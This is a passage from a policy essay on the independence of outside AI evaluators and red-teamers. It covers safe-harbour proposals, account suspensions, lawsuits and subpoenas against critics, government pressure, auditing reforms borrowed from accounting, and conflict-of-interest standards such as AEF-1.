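In March 2024, 23 researchers described these risks and proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024). They reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had other reasons for them.

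The case the paper did describe was that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its co-authors. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation and didn't refund the hundreds of dollars he had spent on subscriptions. It also made it harder to open new accounts by blocking credit cards and email addresses. Its terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

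Longpre and colleagues also described how the fear of suspension affected researchers who kept testing. Some chose milder tests, such as producing offensive text instead of offensive images. Some shared their results only with close contacts, and many waited to see what happened to whoever went first. If these behaviors are common, the published record underrepresents the worst flaws, even if no company has ever blocked a paper.

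Several developers already had safe harbours (promises not to punish good-faith research), but these mostly covered ordinary security problems such as breaking into someone's account. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers whose work embarrassed either company couldn't rely on its promise.

The proposal asked companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research, would treat it as authorised under the computer-misuse law, and would waive any terms that forbade it. Under the technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an open appeals process and restore any account it had suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details private for an agreed period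 (usually 90 days) and leave other people's data alone, and the company would no longer be the only judge of whether they had acted in good faith.

More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the letter, though exactly what this covered remained unclear. Other companies were slower, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still asking for protection from both lawsuits and suspensions. They pointed out that companies could promise most of this in their own terms without a new law.

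The same month, HackerOne (2026), a company that helps organisations run testing programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any developer can adopt. Developers can no longer use a lack of suitable terms as an excuse, but the safe harbour protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

### Why companies want limits

Companies have good reasons to restrict some of this testing. A request for help with a nerve agent looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a poisoner, and a poisoner may get the answer before the company works out who asked. Other people can copy published attacks. Researchers who test a flaw that reveals other users' conversations will see those conversations. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and someone who sends millions of prompts and calls it research might be collecting the answers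 to train a rival model.

Longpre and colleagues replied that their safe harbour would protect only people who had followed the rules, which an investigation could establish afterwards, and that malicious use would stay illegal. This addresses the concern about lawsuits better than the concern about the poisoner, whom a later investigation would not stop. They also suggested that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access and take responsibility for any misuse, which is a stronger proposal for the most dangerous subjects. Meta had already shared users' data with researchers through the University of Michigan in a similar way.

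They admitted that a company could still pick friendly institutions and leave out critical ones. A university that had to answer for misuse might also turn down its most adventurous researchers, so the chilling effect would come from the university instead of the company.

None of these reasons justifies every restriction. For example, a company can ban prompts about nerve agents and still let an artist check whether its product copies film stills.

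### The copyright ruling

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201. In the 2024 round, a petitioner asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters, including academics from the safe harbour group, wanted it to cover research into other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

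Film and software groups opposed the request as too broad, because manufacturers were putting AI into products as ordinary as Blu-ray players. They also argued that the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Office had no power to waive. One group said that policymakers should settle the open questions about security, privacy and intellectual property.

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, largely agreed with that last argument. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she accepted that the research was important and probably didn't infringe copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption because section 1201 wasn't what was stopping the researchers. Someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with a valid password, and most district courts that had considered the point held that this isn't circumvention.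 Someone who waits before sending more prompts is complying with a usage limit. Perlmutter also quoted the safe harbour paper, which had conceded that legal protection alone would not stop companies from suspending accounts. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full that October.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that although the Office refused the exemption, it also concluded that section 1201 does not cover prompts that bypass safeguards. A researcher whom a company threatens under that section for using such prompts can now cite the ruling. But she has no exemption if her work involves breaking encryption for reasons other than security, and she could still face a claim under the computer-misuse law.

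Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. According to HackerOne (2025), the policy doesn't explicitly cover tests for other kinds of harm, such as discrimination. It also applies only to prosecutions, so companies can still sue researchers.

A new round of exemptions is under way, and supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026. But if Perlmutter's reasoning was right, even a broad exemption would not prevent companies from suspending researchers' accounts.

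### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Social-media companies had used similar powers a few years earlier. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and information about why they were shown each ad. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to stop. They refused, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts.

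Facebook said the extension collected information about people who hadn't consented, and that the company had to protect privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Two days after the ban, a senior Commission official wrote to Facebook that the order didn't prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

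Facebook cut off the researchers without a lawsuit and without having to prove its privacy argument to anyone. The regulator's letter undermined one of its reasons but didn't restore their accounts. The researchers also lost access to Facebook's own research tools, and Edelson said other researchers and journalists who relied on the project for data were cut off as well.

### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

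In 2023, X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports accusing X of allowing hate speech and misinformation to spread. X claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by scraping (automatically collecting) posts. Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supported CCDH in court, notes that X also sued under a computer-misuse law.

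Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit on 25 March 2024. He relied on a California law that lets courts quickly throw out lawsuits aimed at speech on matters of public interest, and wrote that the case was "about punishing the defendants for their speech", as quoted in MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. X appealed, arguing that its claims were about data security, not speech.

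A company can have a real interest in preventing scraping, which may collect users' personal data. But one would expect a company worried mainly about data to seek compensation for the costs of the scraping itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* explains that the Institute and other civil-liberties groups had urged the court not to let companies use contract claims to recover losses caused only by criticism.

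At the appeal hearing on 30 September 2026, one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). CCDH had won in the lower court and seemed likely to win the appeal, but it had been in court for three years.

X has also sued Media Matters, which says it has spent millions of dollars on its defence. Some of X's suits against the group are in Ireland and Singapore, where a California law against suits over speech offers little protection. Media Matters persuaded a judge to stop X from pursuing those foreign suits, but an appeals court overturned the order in December 2025 because the group had asked for it too late, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

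These cases also affected people whom X never sued. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared Musk might sue them. X had named only a handful of defendants by then.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a company can send one to someone it isn't suing. OpenAI did this in 2025 during its legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was challenging its plan to become a more conventional business. That October, NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI that had received subpoenas.

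One group OpenAI subpoenaed was Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation and had supported SB 53, a California bill on AI safety disclosures. In August, a sheriff's deputy came to the door while Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was having dinner with his wife. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reports two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin personally. OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, and for communications with Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said that none existed. He said OpenAI also wanted his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees, and he accused it of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics. He gave his full account only after SB 53 had passed.

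Another recipient was the Midas Project, a watchdog that had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know which former employees, congressional offices and potential investors the group had spoken to, and what it had said to them. The Midas Project said it had never taken money from Musk or spoken to him, and had publicly criticised his AI company, xAI.

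OpenAI's Jason Kwon denied trying to intimidate anyone. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and links to competitors. The Decoder reports that he also said using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard, and that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on aligning it with other standards.

Kwon's explanation accounts for part of what OpenAI asked for. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so it was reasonable to ask whether Musk was behind it. A critic's funding also matters, as an evaluator's does. But OpenAI could have learned whether Musk paid for the Midas Project without a list of the former employees its founder had talked to. Such a list would help a company find the sources of damaging stories, whether or not OpenAI wanted it for that.

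A former employee who sees a watchdog receive a demand like this has reason to stop talking to watchdogs, even if a court later narrows the demand or the watchdog never complies. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news reports about the subpoena. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he suggests that making a group uninsurable could be another way to limit its speech. OpenAI may not have foreseen the insurers' refusal, but the effect on a group with one employee would be much the same either way.

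### Counting research that never happened

The closest measurements of how often such pressure works come from other fields, including public health. For *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted researchers from 208 published trials of ways to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. They asked whether the trial's funder had done any of seven things, such as delaying publication, asking for different conclusions or trying to discredit a member of the team.

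Researchers from 104 trials replied, a response rate of 50%. Of the 98 who answered the questions about suppression, 18 (18%) reported at least one instance. The most common was a funder's reluctance to publish results it thought unfavourable, which 9% reported. The true share who experienced suppression could range from about 9%, if none of the people who didn't reply had experienced it, to 59%, if all of them had.

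None of the researchers whose trials had only industry funding reported suppression. The highest rate, 28%, was among those funded by government bodies other than dedicated research agencies, such as health departments. The groups were too small to show that these differences were real, but the result is a reason not to assume that public funding removes the pressure. The survey asked about funders, who have more influence over a trial than an AI company has over an outside researcher, so the 18% can't be assumed to apply to independent AI research.

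McCrabb and colleagues thought 18% was an underestimate, partly because they found authors through published papers, so their survey missed any trial that a funder had kept from being published at all. A similar survey of AI researchers would miss even more people, because a researcher who reads the terms of service and picks another subject has no study, paper or threat to report.

A company can look more tolerant in a survey of researchers who tested its models because its reputation has frightened others away. For example, if 100 researchers test a company's models and 20 are threatened, a survey of them will find that 20% were threatened. If 15 of those 20 had expected threats and studied something else, the survey would cover the remaining 85 and find five who were threatened, or about 6%.

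Counting published papers has a similar problem. If adverse findings about a model become rarer, the model may be safer or fewer people may be looking. The count can also rise as the field grows, even if researchers still avoid one litigious company. A better method would be to ask researchers early in the process, for example by surveying all applicants for grants to study AI systems about the projects they considered and dropped.

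### Governments as a source of pressure

Officials can threaten researchers in ways that companies can't. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to data. US officials condemned the fine and then announced that they had barred several foreign experts who supported regulating technology companies. One was CCDH's British head, Imran Ahmed, a lawful permanent resident who lived in the United States with his wife and child, both American citizens. *December 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2026) notes that the announcement put him at immediate risk of arrest. He also faced possible removal from the country, in addition to the money that X's lawsuit could cost his organisation.

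The best-documented case inside government involves Perlmutter, the official who had ruled on the AI research exemption. In May 2025 her office published an early version of a report on whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. The report concluded that this depends on the facts of each case, a less favorable answer than AI companies had hoped for. The Trump administration tried to remove her shortly afterwards.

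The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. The administration dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Perlmutter's superior, the same week, so it may have wanted control of the whole institution. The government later told a court that training on copyrighted text is, on its own, highly transformative fair use, which is much closer to the companies' position. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* also reports that on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend an order keeping Perlmutter in office while her case continued.

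The public evidence about government institutes that test AI models is more about what they study than what they conclude. WIRED reported in March 2025 that new instructions for scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness" and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

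An elected government is entitled to set priorities for its own scientists, and neither change is evidence that anyone altered a finding. CAISI later found the serious vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI disclosed. But its staff are in a weaker position than Perlmutter, whose case depends partly on whether the president can remove an official whom the Librarian appoints. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary can change its instructions again and whom the president can fire at will.

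## Payment reforms, disclosure rules and evaluator standards

Evaluators and their clients can agree on rules that reduce the everyday pressures of fees, friendships and job offers, although evaluators can't stop a government from dismissing an official or a company from filing a lawsuit. Accountants, doctors and scientific journals have used such rules for decades. AI evaluators are now writing their own, but NPR found in September 2026 that they still had no uniform set.

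### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and decide who qualifies as an evaluator. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be roughly $10 million to $50 million by the paper's estimate. The proposal was inspired by Germany's TÜV inspection associations. More than 20 business owners founded the first of these to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

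A fund like this removes an auditor's fear of losing the client. In the earlier example, the auditor endorsed a false claim because that had an expected cost of $400,000, while publishing the truth would have cost her a $300,000 contract and $200,000 in legal fees. If a fund awarded the contracts and ignored developers' complaints, publishing would cost her only the legal fees, so she would publish her adverse finding.

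The best evidence for pooled payment is the Gujarat experiment, though it can't separate the pool's effect from the effects of random assignment and repeat checks. Random assignment would also be harder in AI. A fund can't send a biology group to test a model's hacking skills, so it might have only two or three candidates for each job, and developers would soon learn which was lenient.

Koivula and Tlaie want the companies' own industry body to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", so a company could pay into the fund and still refuse to let an evaluator in. It could also stop paying. Because every contributor gains when the public thinks AI is safe, a fund that needs their money next year might prefer evaluators who go easy on the whole industry.

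The proposed sums also look small now that Anthropic expects to invest about $200 million a year in evaluation capacity, four times the largest contribution Koivula and Tlaie expected from a company. If companies paid into the fund but kept their direct contracts, evaluators would still have more to gain from pleasing the companies than from pleasing the fund.

A simpler reform is to fix the evaluator's fee in advance, whatever she finds. This stops the developer from openly paying more for a favorable result, but the evaluator may still hope to be hired again. An evaluator who earns $300,000 for one assessment and expects three more has $900,000 of future work at stake, even if none of her contracts ties her pay to her conclusions. A developer could reduce this pressure by committing to all four assessments at the start and giving up the right to cancel.

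### Checking the evaluator's work

Repeat checks make a false endorsement more likely to be exposed. The auditor in the example thought she had a 10% chance of exposure. Suppose a second team repeats one assessment in five, as in Gujarat, and catches a false endorsement 80% of the time. Her chance of exposure rises to about 24%, and the expected penalty from $300,000 to about $730,000. She would then publish the truth even if the developer still controlled her next contract.

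In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign financial auditors of companies listed in the United States. The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, could inspect only some of these auditors because some countries kept its inspectors out. Auditors who were open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The inspections may not explain the whole difference, since countries that exclude inspectors may differ in other ways too.

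Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of how good the audits are. To repeat an evaluation, such a body would need access to the model as the first evaluator saw it, but developers replace models every few months. Rereading the first evaluator's raw records would be cheaper. It could expose softened wording or a careless count, but not a dangerous behaviour the first evaluator never tested for.

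### What US law changed after Enron

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed the following year after misleading investors about its debts and profits. Koivula and Tlaie argue that the consulting money led Andersen to ignore the deception to avoid upsetting a valuable client. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the oversight board and changed the relationship between auditors and the companies they audit.

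- An audit firm can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. It can still give tax advice if the company's audit committee approves.
- The audit committee, whose members are directors independent of management, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
- The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over after five years.
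- A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.
- Company officers may not coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading.

Researchers have found mixed evidence that consulting fees corrupted audits. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. Companies that had paid their auditors to design financial systems or run internal audits were not clearly more likely to need corrections. Those that had paid for unspecified other services were somewhat more likely to need them, while those that had paid for tax advice were less likely, perhaps because the tax work taught auditors more about the business. A ban on non-audit services may therefore remove some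 useful knowledge as well as a source of bias.

Separate rules restrict auditors' business relationships with the companies they audit, and these are more relevant to Accenture's position. In the 1990s, Ernst & Young audited the software company PeopleSoft while jointly marketing its products and installing them for customers. In 2004, a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking new public-company audit clients for six months over this relationship, although the case didn't depend on any error in PeopleSoft's accounts. Under a similar rule for AI, Accenture would probably have to choose between evaluating Claude and building a business around it. Anthropic might then lose an evaluator with useful experience, because large firms with AI expertise usually also sell AI.

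The change in who hires the auditor is easier to copy. Under the White House accord, an independent board committee receives the reports, but the published terms don't put that committee in charge of hiring the evaluator. A company could give its committee that job now, without waiting for a common fund. The directors would still want the company to do well, but they might be less eager than the managers to hide a problem that the managers had caused.

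### Does rotation help?

Rotating evaluators limits the time they have to build up favours and friendships with a client. The US Congress required individual audit partners to rotate, but not whole firms. At its request, the General Accounting Office studied firm rotation and concluded in 2003 that it might not be the most efficient way to make auditors more independent. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow longer.

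Studies of firm rotation give little support to the idea that long relationships cause bad audits. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely during an audit firm's first three years with a client, and no more likely after a long relationship. New auditors don't know where a company's problems are. But companies in trouble may also change auditors more often, which would make the early years look worse than they are.

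The case for rotating individuals is stronger. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) found that Australian partners who had been with a client for a long time were less likely to warn that it might fail. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that under compulsory rotation in China, auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner probably took more care because a colleague was about to review the files. If so, rotation also works as a second check.

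Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate between AI companies after a set period. This would help little at OpenAI for now, because Apollo's team stays for four months and Transluce's for six weeks. Those teams are more likely to leave before they understand the company than to become too attached to it. In a longer arrangement, such as METR's at Anthropic, the evaluator could change who leads each assessment and keep the rest of the team. The evidence from auditing supports this more than it supports replacing METR with a group that has to start again.

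### Job offers and recusal

A cooling-off period makes an evaluator wait before joining a company she has assessed, so a favourable report can't lead straight to a job there. Brundage and colleagues want these periods to apply in both directions, which would also stop someone from leaving a company and evaluating it a month later. The study of credit-rating analysts who inflated their ratings of firms they were about to join supports requiring a wait before evaluators join companies they have assessed. But a year is a long time to wait in AI, and a good researcher might turn down a job at an evaluation organisation to avoid the restriction. The organisation could pay her for the waiting period, if it can afford to.

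Recusal is quicker, since only the person with the conflict steps aside. Bak-Coleman cites the rules that two American heart associations use when writing medical guidelines. Under these rules, a panel member with ties to a company can discuss a drug that competes with the company's own, but can't vote on the affected recommendations. This lets the panel use the member's knowledge, but the member can still influence the people who vote.

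*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined how much the votes of advisers with financial conflicts matter. At 73% of 221 meetings, at least one member or voting consultant had disclosed a conflict, but only about 1% of those people were recused. Excluding everyone with a conflict would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug under review, but it would not have changed any majority. This suggests that the conflicted votes did limited damage, though vote counts don't measure whether those members persuaded others.

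AI evaluators have fewer people to spare. If one of the six people on Apollo's team at OpenAI had to step aside, OpenAI would have to approve a replacement.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure leaves the conflict of interest in place and relies on readers to adjust for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested how well this works. Students guessed the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another student who had studied the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and only some of the students they advised knew this.

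| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards accurate guesses | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| Rewards high guesses, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| Rewards high guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the advice more biased. Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice too little, and they earned less than students who didn't know about it. Cain and colleagues suggested that the advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the other student to discount their advice, and because they felt that fair warning entitled them to exaggerate.

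Later experiments found that the effects of disclosure depend on the setting. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private. A director who meets an evaluator every month might therefore feel this pressure, unlike someone reading the evaluator's report at home.

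Disclosure rules can also lead advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it tended to refuse it, and they then gave better advice. The students in the coin-jar experiment could not refuse theirs. AI evaluators can often decide whether to take a client's money or discuss a job with the client, so a disclosure rule may help mainly by discouraging them from doing either.

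### AEF-1 and its checklist

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. One condition is that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Another requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. The evaluator must also have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and more specific questions cover topics such as equity and current jobs.

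People involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to this standard after his first essay criticised their ties to AI companies and donors. He replied in a second essay, calling the standard "Swiss cheese". By his count, nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work. He says it leaves out decades of research on conflicts of interest, and notes that medical journal editors manage with a policy of about a page.

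Bak-Coleman's best objection is that the question about current jobs leaves out past jobs and job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about ties from the previous 48 months. Tom Cunningham, who worked on the METR report, had a job at OpenAI within that period, but Bak-Coleman found no mention of it in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

The standard's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts plainly covers a job offer, but it depends on what the evaluator considers relevant. METR disclosed its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, but apparently no one disclosed Cunningham's old job, which a question about the last four years would have caught.

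METR only began in 2022, so the disclosure question would produce a long list from many evaluators. This is a minor drawback, because journals that ask authors to report such ties don't ask them to stop publishing.

Bak-Coleman uses an invented example to show how little the checklist reveals. A man gives his sister his shares in an AI company and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question would reveal any of this. A rule about shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant would not cover the sister's shares. An honest evaluator would report everything under the general requirement, but a dishonest one could answer every question truthfully and later say that nobody had asked about sisters. The specific questions therefore matter most for evaluators who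 are least likely to volunteer information.

The condition about control covers the developer under evaluation but not its competitors, so a group controlled by Anthropic could still evaluate OpenAI. Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's investment if Anthropic still holds it, but the standard wouldn't stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it's unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The heart associations' rule is better here because it treats a tie to a competitor as relevant.

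He also objects that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access as leverage. He is right, but no standard for evaluators could do that, because only the developer can promise to invite them back. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent on the company they assess, but any group that studies unreleased models depends on the developer to supply them. A developer could address this by guaranteeing, before the first report, several rounds of access, just as it could guarantee several fees.

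His last complaint is that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, and almost anyone with a pension owns a little of the large technology companies. A workable rule might cover only donors who provide more than a tenth of an evaluator's income, and only their large holdings in the companies it evaluates.

### METR's reasonable person

METR's conflict-of-interest policy relies mainly on judging whether a conflict would reduce a reasonable outsider's trust in the assessment, and less on a list of questions. Before making that judgment, staff write down the full details of the conflict and what the person involved contributed. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses those that remain.

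The test can catch problems that nobody thought to put on a checklist. METR's technical staff now include Ryan Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected of a leak, which he denies. If he were to help assess OpenAI, questions about jobs and shares wouldn't reveal this dispute, but a reasonable reader would want to know about it and might worry that he would be too harsh.

The weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine what a reasonable outsider would think. They know and probably like the colleague with the conflict, and they may be short of people to replace him. Like the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment, they could be sincere and still biased. METR could instead ask a dozen strangers with no connection to AI companies to read the details of each conflict and give their view before METR decides who will work on an assessment.

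### Applying the checklist to Transluce

In August 2026, Transluce published an evaluation of how AI models respond to people in mental health crises, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled with requests such as one for a story about suicide. The AI Evaluator Forum cites the evaluation as an early use of AEF-1.

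Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives unusually exact funding figures. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and Transluce received no revenue from the companies themselves. The table compares four of AEF-1's requirements with what Transluce and Bak-Coleman have published.

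| AEF-1 requirement | What is public | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Companies gave no revenue in 2025; employees' donations had no conditions | Whether Transluce worries about losing donors who supply 38% of its revenue |
| The evaluator publishes and follows a conflict policy | The policy is online and gives the shares of revenue | How many employees gave, and whether losing one of them would hurt |
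| The evaluator discloses potential conflicts | OpenAI and Anthropic shared anonymised information about real chats; both companies and Google DeepMind gave privileged access | Whether hopes of more access affected the wording |
| Nobody on the evaluation currently works for the developer or a direct competitor | Luke Hewitt, a co-author, had previously consulted for OpenAI | How recent or valuable a past job was, since the question covers only current work |

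Transluce could pass all four checks, but readers would learn little from the passes alone. The 32% figure is much more useful. Any influence from the donations would probably favour Anthropic more than OpenAI, so readers could compare Anthropic's results with those that other evaluators get from similar tests.

It is still uncertain whether employees' donations would make an evaluator stricter or more lenient. Employees who give their own money to an evaluator may be the ones who worry most about their employer's safety record, and may want the evaluator to be strict. But if their wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares, a damaging report could leave them with less to give.

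Transluce accepted and disclosed these donations, all of which METR's rule would have barred. METR's rule is cleaner, but METR can attract other donors more easily. If Transluce had followed the same rule in 2025 and found no replacement funding, it would have had 38% less to spend.

### Assurance levels and the September letter

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four assurance levels. It recommends the first as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At the second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. They might read the records of a release decision as well as test the model. The paper also calls for an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop being true,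 which would prevent a company from citing an outdated endorsement for a new model.

The paper treats independence separately from access, because an auditor with second-level access could still be hoping for a job at the company. It proposes compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Its co-authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know auditing well but whose organisations would gain from a larger market for it.

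According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Neither deep access nor independence would resolve this concern. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the results publicly. A company would then find it harder to ignore the findings, because everyone could see which claim had failed.

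The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the letter that more than 100 researchers signed in September, goes furthest in addressing pressure from the companies. It sets limits on commercial ties and includes several demands about what companies may do to evaluators.

- Companies should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and the evaluator's funding should be secure even if its findings are unwelcome.
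- Companies should embed several evaluation groups and encourage them to say where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board, and one-on-one with relevant employees.
- Companies may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect things such as trade secrets, customers' data and public safety.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

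Using several evaluators would also make it harder for a company to publicize only favorable findings, provided that every evaluator can publish its own. Secure funding would remove the threat of losing a contract. But the letter doesn't specify who should provide the money, and its terms bind only companies that accept them.

Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce agreed to assess OpenAI without employee-like access and without publishing any results about internal-only models. It disclosed both limits, and the public may well learn more from a small pilot than it would have from a refusal. But if even people who signed a list of "minimum conditions" have to accept less, developers have little reason to treat the list as a minimum. Evaluators would have a stronger position if they all agreed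 to turn down contracts below a certain standard, though any group that broke the agreement could then become the only one with access.

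## Laws that protect researchers and require outside evaluation

The researchers who signed the September letter can't make a company accept their minimum conditions, but a legislature can. It can ban companies from punishing people who report a danger, or require companies to allow outside evaluation. A ban on punishment helps a researcher only after she has spoken, and she may have to go to court to enforce it. Requiring evaluation helps earlier, because the company can no longer threaten to end outside evaluation, though it may still choose who does it. By December 2026, California and the European Union had protections in force for people who report dangers, but neither they nor the US Congress had required regular outside evaluation of frontier models.

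### SB 53 and the safety employee

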